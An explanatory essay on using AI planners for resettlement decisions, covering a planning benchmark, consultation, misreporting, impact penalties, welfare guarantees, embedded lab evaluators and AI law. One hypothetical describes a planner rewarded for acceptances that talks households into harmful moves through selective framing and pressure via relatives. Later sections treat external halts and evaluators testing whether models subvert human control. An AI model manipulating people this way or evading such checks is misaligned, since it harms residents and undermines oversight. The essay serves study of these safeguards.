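Choosing a canton is much simpler than planning a town. In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 405 scenarios from professional examinations and university courses, with American and Chinese versions. They gave it to 25 language models and graded the answers using rubrics and a panel of five experts. The table shows the average score for all the models and for the best one, Claude Haiku 4.5.

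| Level | What the question asks | All models | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | pick the correct statement | 89.6% | 96% |
| Understand | pick every correct statement | 55.3% | 70% |
| Apply | solve a planning case | 76.2% | 97% |
| Analyze | judge whether a claim is true | 81.8% | 94% |
| Evaluate | supply the term that fits a description | 37.9% | 65% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that models analyse well but lack precise understanding, because planning concepts depend on particular laws and institutions. The format of the questions may explain part of the pattern. A model that guesses will get about half the true-or-false questions right but will seldom pick every correct statement from a list. One of the "evaluate" questions, which are meant to come closest to testing practical wisdom, asks for the name of a theory of city structure, so a low score there is weak evidence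 about a model's judgement.

The written answers are more informative. Some models invented regulations by blending rules from different places. When asked whether to relax a zoning rule to allow affordable housing in an established neighbourhood, models typically listed the considerations and advised balancing everyone's interests. Deng and colleagues count this as a failure, and it is one for a professional whose job is to make recommendations. But in a resettlement decision, it might be better for a model to leave the choice to people who are accountable to the residents.

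Models also scored highest on the countries that probably appeared most in their training data. American models scored 13.6 points higher on the American questions than on the Chinese ones, while Chinese models scored about the same on both. An AI planner may therefore be least reliable in remote rural districts, where much resettlement takes place and which few people have written about.

The test is weak evidence of what the best current systems can do. Of the 25 models, 22 were open models with no more than 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The other three were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that newer models might do better but suspect that the main weaknesses are permanent. Their own results give reason to doubt this, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 91 per cent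 on the American questions, including 83 per cent at the "evaluate" level, where the 25 models averaged 44 per cent.

### Will the objective give the knowledge any weight?

Swiss officials could have known from research cited by Bansak and colleagues that refugees who go to the side of the French–German language border where they speak the language are more than twice as likely to work over the next five years. But the rules require each canton to take its share of several nationalities, which largely prevented GeoMatch from using this. The rules have a reasonable purpose, to share responsibility between cantons, but they also show that a government can have useful information and still require a planner to ignore it.

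More data can't determine how much weight each aim should get. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the Work Projects Administration, an American jobs agency of the 1930s, had to choose between helping the unemployed at once and stimulating the wider economy. A computer can optimize any combination of aims once somebody has set the weights, so the researcher Benjamin Recht's remark, quoted in the essay, that "you can't optimize a trade-off" is slightly too strong. But setting the weights is a political decision, and if a planner's objective leaves out fit with a place, the planner will sacrifice that fit, however well it has measured it.

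People who expect to lose from a plan can press for a different objective, and governments often hold meetings to hear them. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, describe how such meetings can absorb objections without changing anything, which they call the legibility trap. An agency records participation in forms it can file, such as attendance counts and coded feedback. These records can include suggestions about how a system should work, but not the objection that it should not exist.

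Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents from three American cases, including Allegheny County's model for scoring reports of child neglect. The county reported holding six meetings about the project and named staff, service providers and a judge among the participants, but no document mentions participation by the families whose records the model uses. Other researchers found that affected families objected to treating poverty as a sign of neglect. This objection does not appear in the official documents, even as one that officials considered and rejected, so a language model summarizing them would miss it.

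In Detroit the objection did reach the decision-makers. The police had begun using facial recognition in 2017 under a contract signed without public input. In September 2020 the organizer Tawana Petty told the city council that the technology was racially biased and that the city was using it against Black residents. One councillor answered that crime victims wanted every possible tool, and the council renewed the contract. This looks like a lost vote, because the council had the information and gave something else more weight. Pandey and Saxena instead treat it as the same trap.

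Of the three cases, Oakland, California, came closest to avoiding the problem. Its council must consider a privacy commission's advice before approving surveillance technology, and must find that the benefits outweigh the costs. But the advice isn't binding, and the commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents the commission requested. Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases to illustrate different forms of the problem, so the cases can't show how common it is.

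### Who has a reason to report the truth?

People change what they report when decisions depend on it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recounts that senior officials in China have promoted or sidelined provincial leaders partly on economic growth, and that local officials have learned to manipulate the figures. Under Mao, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. If senior officials start to rely on summaries written by a language model, their subordinates can fill the files it reads with favourable documents.

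The people facing a move have reasons to misreport too. Suppose a planner asks each household what it would lose by moving, pays that amount, and moves everyone who reports a loss below 10. A household that would lose 4 can report 9 and be overpaid by 5. A household that would lose 12 may report 0 because it fears losing its food aid, and the planner would then wrongly move it. A better language model won't necessarily detect either false report, because both households can give a plausible account.

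Direct observation avoids some of the problems of false reporting. Satellite images could have exposed the false harvest reports in China, if the leadership had wanted to check. But people can also change what a satellite records. The villagers of Mahambe in Tanzania rebuilt their houses in a straight line to satisfy officials, and a photograph from above would have shown a model village.

Governments that punish open dissent also remove the examples an AI system could use to learn to predict it, according to research the essay cites. An Ethiopian official in 1985 or a Tibetan county head in 2020 would have had the same trouble finding out which villages a move was hurting, because people there had learned to keep quiet.

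GeoMatch largely avoided these problems. Employers reported who was working, the refugees did not know which group they were in, and nobody's pay depended on the result. If the Swiss government funded cantons according to how well their refugees did compared with GeoMatch's predictions, a canton might gain by pushing people into short, unsuitable jobs. The employment records would then become a less reliable guide to how the refugees were doing.

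## Which safeguards would carry over to an AI planner?

Safeguards fail when the people who run them benefit from distorting them, as the officials who collected signatures in Tibet did. An AI planner could make this worse, because the same system might write the offer, estimate each household's losses and predict whether the move could be undone.

### Consent when the planner writes the offer

Consent protected people when they could refuse and stay where they were, as the residents of Gaultois did. The nearest counterpart for an AI planner is a fixed limit on its actions. It can propose a move, but it must remove any household that refuses from the plan, and it can't cut services to change the household's answer. If the planner's objective instead rewards agreement, it has a reason to get more households to agree, even if they don't want to move.

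Take the village where moving would gain 60 households $100 a year each and cost the other 40 households $200 each. If only the 60 agree, the village gains $6,000 a year. Suppose the planner scores a point for every acceptance and talks 30 of the other 40 into moving. Agreement reaches 90 per cent, enough to pass Newfoundland's 1965 rule, but the village's gain disappears:

(60 × 100) − (30 × 200) = 0

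The planner could persuade families without lying to or threatening anyone. It could choose which facts to mention first, approach each family through its most persuasive relative, and keep answering objections at any hour. It could do this for every family at once, while officials in Tibet had to visit households one by one.

Common habits in machine learning may push designers in this direction. Rosenfeld and Xu observe that research usually treats people's responses to algorithms as an obstacle, such as attempts to game the system. In one of their examples, a school uses a model to choose students for extra help, and some decline, leaving places empty. A planner scored on filled places would try to correct those refusals, even if the students had good reasons for them.

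A government could remove much of the planner's motive to talk households into moving by having somebody else present the offer, with funding that doesn't depend on the answer. It could also test the planner's messages by sending them to a randomly chosen half of the households and giving the other half a plain fact sheet from an independent adviser. If the messages raise acceptance, but a larger share of the people who accepted after getting them want to go back a year later, the planner is probably talking people into moves that are bad for them. The test would miss regrets that take more than a year to appear.

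Individual consent can't cover decisions that affect a whole area, because one household can't decline a reservoir or the closure of the only clinic. A vote is the nearest substitute, but the losing minority must then rely on other protections.

### Objectives that count losses

Compensation often failed because the people who approved a project did not have to pay for the damage. For an AI planner, the equivalent of having to pay is an objective that scores a plan lower when it leaves anyone worse off. The table compares three plans for three groups of equal size, with present incomes of 10, 10 and 4.

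| | Incomes of A, B and C | Sum | Minimum | No-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 20, 14, 2 | 36 (1st) | 2 (3rd) | rejected, because C loses |
| Plan 2 | 9, 12, 8 | 29 (2nd) | 8 (1st) | rejected, because A loses |
| Plan 3 | 11, 11, 5 | 27 (3rd) | 5 (2nd) | accepted |

A planner that maximizes the sum chooses Plan 1, which halves the income of the poorest group. One that maximizes the lowest income chooses Plan 2, and one that is not allowed to make anybody worse off has to settle for Plan 3.

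The no-loss rule looks better once the planner can add payments. If group A pays 4 to group C under Plan 1, incomes become 16, 14 and 6. Everyone gains, and the total is still 36. A planner told to maximize the sum without causing any losses would therefore look for such a payment.

Promised payments should not count as compensation. The World Bank's current rules normally require borrowers to pay before they take land, and software could enforce something similar by blocking each group of moves until households in the previous group confirm that their money has arrived. That would work only if officials couldn't pressure people into confirming falsely.

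Both alternatives to the sum can give absurd results if a planner follows them literally. Maximizing the minimum would justify cutting groups A and B from 10 to 5 to raise group C from 4 to 4.1. A strict no-loss rule would block almost every project.

There are intermediate objectives. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use a family of averages called power means:

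W = [(u₁^q + u₂^q + … + u_N^q) ÷ N]^(1/q)

Here u₁ to u_N are the satisfaction levels of the N people in the society. With *q* = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *q* give more weight to people who are badly off, and as *q* falls without limit the result approaches the satisfaction level of the worst-off person. If income stands in for satisfaction and *q* is −1, Plan 2 scores 9.4, Plan 3 scores 7.9, the present situation scores 6.7 and Plan 1 scores 4.8, so Plan 1 would be worse than doing nothing.

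Somebody still has to choose *q*, and no value of *q* will reveal a loss that nobody measured. A family that keeps its income but loses its neighbours would pass the no-loss test. Letting the family refuse the payment and stay is a better check, because the family knows how much its neighbours matter to it.

### Keeping a way back

Resettled people could undo a bad move when their old homes and land were still available, and governments could limit the harm by starting with a few villages. A government could also introduce an AI planner in stages, using it in a few districts chosen by lottery and keeping the old system elsewhere for comparison. Skipping the staged introduction is tempting because software can apply a new rule everywhere overnight. Although engineers can restore an earlier version of the program in minutes, doing so won't rebuild a neighbourhood already demolished under its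 plan.

An impact measure is an attempt to make the system itself avoid lasting changes. The idea became widely known through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, which describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster. A designer can't list everything the robot should leave alone, but can subtract a general penalty for change:

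score = objective − λ × impact

Suppose relocation would raise a planner's service figure by 10 and have an impact of 6, while on-site upgrading would raise the figure by 7 and have an impact of 1. The two options score the same when the penalty weight λ is 0.6, and upgrading scores higher when λ is above that. Now suppose the government leaves the old houses standing and gives nobody else the land for several years, which lowers the impact of relocation to 2. Relocation then scores higher whenever λ is below 3. The penalty thus gives the planner a reason to preserve the old homes.

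Researchers have proposed several ways to measure an AI system's impact. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018) counted how many situations a system had made harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Alexander Turner and colleagues later penalized changes in a system's ability to achieve a range of other goals. The best-known tests used small grid worlds and a simple game called SafeLife. Impact measures are therefore still a research idea, and there is little evidence that they would work at the scale of a town.

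Resettlement also exposes a gap in both measures, because they track only what the system could still do. A planner might keep the ability to move a village back while the villagers had no right to return. A better measure would track whether families could choose to go back. The penalty would also need exceptions for emergencies, since a planner that avoided all large changes might fail to evacuate a village below a volcano.

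A penalty still leaves the decision to the planner, so an outside body needs the power to halt the programme. The World Bank could withdraw its share of the funding for the Sardar Sarovar dam, but it could not stop the dam. To halt an AI planner's programme, the outside body would need to control something the planner can't do without, such as the authority to issue orders. It should also lose nothing when the programme stops, so a court might be suitable.

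Shutting down the whole program could endanger the people it has already moved. Ethiopian settlers depended on state rations, and families moved by an AI planner might similarly depend on its payments. A halt should therefore stop new moves but continue food and cash support under a rule simple enough for staff to apply by hand, such as paying each family what it received last month.

### What a mathematical guarantee would require

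Berdoz and Wattenhofer ask whether anyone could prove in advance that an AI government would choose well. They call a policy "probably approximately aligned" if, from any starting point, it very probably comes close to the highest expected welfare any policy could achieve. They measure welfare by taking a power mean of everyone's satisfaction in each future period and adding these up, with later periods counting for less.

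They prove that such a policy exists if the planner has a sufficiently accurate world model, which gives the probability of every result of every action. For all possible situations and actions, the model's error must satisfy:

error < ε² × (1 − γ)⁶ ÷ (8 × R²)

The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real probabilities and the predicted ones. ε is the permitted shortfall in welfare, R is the range of satisfaction in one period, and γ is how much the next period counts compared with this one.

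Suppose each period is a year, R is 1, and next year counts 95 per cent as much as this year. Total welfare then has a range of 20. If the planner may fall short by 5 per cent of that range, ε is 1 and the error must stay below about two billionths. For a harvest with a 50 per cent chance of failing, the model would have to predict a chance between 49.997 and 50.003 per cent. Estimating that probability so precisely from experience would take roughly 250 million comparable harvests.

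A short-sighted planner is much easier to guarantee. If next year counts only half as much as this year, and the tolerance is still 5 per cent, a prediction within about 0.3 percentage points is good enough. But that planner gives a result ten years away about a thousandth of the weight of a result today, so the earnings that resettled children in Santiago lost as adults would barely affect its decisions.

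The guarantee also depends on people rating predicted states of their whole society. In the example with the more patient planner, the method in the proof needs more than 30 billion simulated outcomes for each action, even with a perfect world model, and every assessor would have to rate all of them. In practice, another model would have to predict the ratings and would add its own errors. The proof also assumes that the population and its preferences stay the same, but Tanzania's villages and schools changed what people wanted from their government.

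Berdoz and Wattenhofer leave the minimum out of their guarantee because a sample can easily miss the worst-off person. If 1 million people out of 12 million act as assessors, they have a 92 per cent chance of missing that person. Protecting the worst-off therefore requires finding them first, and in a resettlement programme they may already have fled.

These conditions are enough for the guarantee but may not all be necessary, so a better method could need far less. Even so, Berdoz and Wattenhofer think such policies are unlikely to be a primary tool for social decisions. They suggest using them instead to filter another system's recommendations. The filter would block an action unless society is likely enough to still be able to reach a chosen level of welfare afterwards. With a poor world model, it would block almost everything.

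The filter resembles an impact measure, but it protects people's options rather than the system's. It has a serious weakness when applied to resettlement because it assesses society as a whole. If welfare is a plain average over 100 equally large villages, ruining one village lowers the average by at most 1 per cent of its range, and the filter might allow that. A government could run the filter separately for each village, but it would need a model that was accurate for each one.

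### Inspectors inside AI companies

Inspectors helped resettled people most when they had both access to the evidence and some influence over what happened next. The experts at Nam Theun 2 had both, unlike the World Bank's Inspection Panel in Ethiopia.

AI companies began admitting outside inspectors on a larger scale in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was getting employee-like access to the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. It can't veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

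A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their terms differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will study whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

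| Evaluator | Access | Who publishes | What the company may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | six staff, employee-like | METR | non-public information, though METR can disclose that this happened |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | six staff for four months, within agreed limits | Apollo Research | confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks, with a few models and selected tests | Transluce | non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |

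OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for further access. Transluce says this is not employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. As one protection, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's findings without redactions.

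The first results from Anthropic show how much redaction can matter. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They could still disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

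A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland office, declined to provide the full report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

That reason for secrecy would be weaker for a system that plans where people live. A government could publish the planner's objective, the weights it gives to different groups, and its results in each district without revealing how the underlying model was built. The government would still need to protect the records of individual households.

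One of OpenAI's conditions would be particularly damaging in a resettlement programme. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A similar rule in Gambella would have let the government suppress much of the testimony about the moves by declining to confirm it.

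The company evaluators study models, training and internal safeguards, so they would not discover that a new village had no water. An AI planner would also need a second group of inspectors on the ground, and resettled people would have to be able to complain to these inspectors without going through the government that moved them. Neither group would achieve much if decision-makers could ignore its findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that evaluations at AI companies "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight.

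### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them, override their output or stop them, but the main duties for such systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions about who gets public benefits. The list doesn't include choosing which settlements to clear, so the duties might not apply at all to a planner that only did that.

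The US federal government has weakened the protection closest to consent. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) explains that a 2024 memorandum directed agencies to notify people about the use of AI, let them opt out, and offer human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept human oversight and appeal but dropped notice and opt-out. People may therefore have a right to appeal a decision without ever learning that AI was involved.

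Written requirements also don't guarantee that agencies act on them. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could confirm implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of 45 federal AI requirements. State law is changing quickly. Colorado, for example, replaced its AI Act in May 2026.

Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council and compared the state's rules with those of other states. They distinguish a duty placed on an agency from a right that an affected person can use. North Carolina's framework tells agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. Duties that help the state keep track of its own systems are already in effect, while AI-specific procedures for challenging and correcting a decision are still advisory. The state has assigned officials and dates to the missing protections,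 so the gap may close.

These rules made the systems legible to the administration before they gave anything to the people affected, an order Scott would have recognized. Gaikwad and colleagues warn that a public list of AI systems may build trust before people have any binding way to challenge those systems, though they present this as a risk to test rather than an established effect.

Even a strong right of appeal would cover only part of what an AI planner does. A family could show that the system had recorded its income wrongly or overlooked a disabled child, but not argue that the planner should have given more weight to neighbours or that the city should have upgraded the district instead of clearing it. Residents would need a way to challenge the objective and the plan together, before the first family moved.
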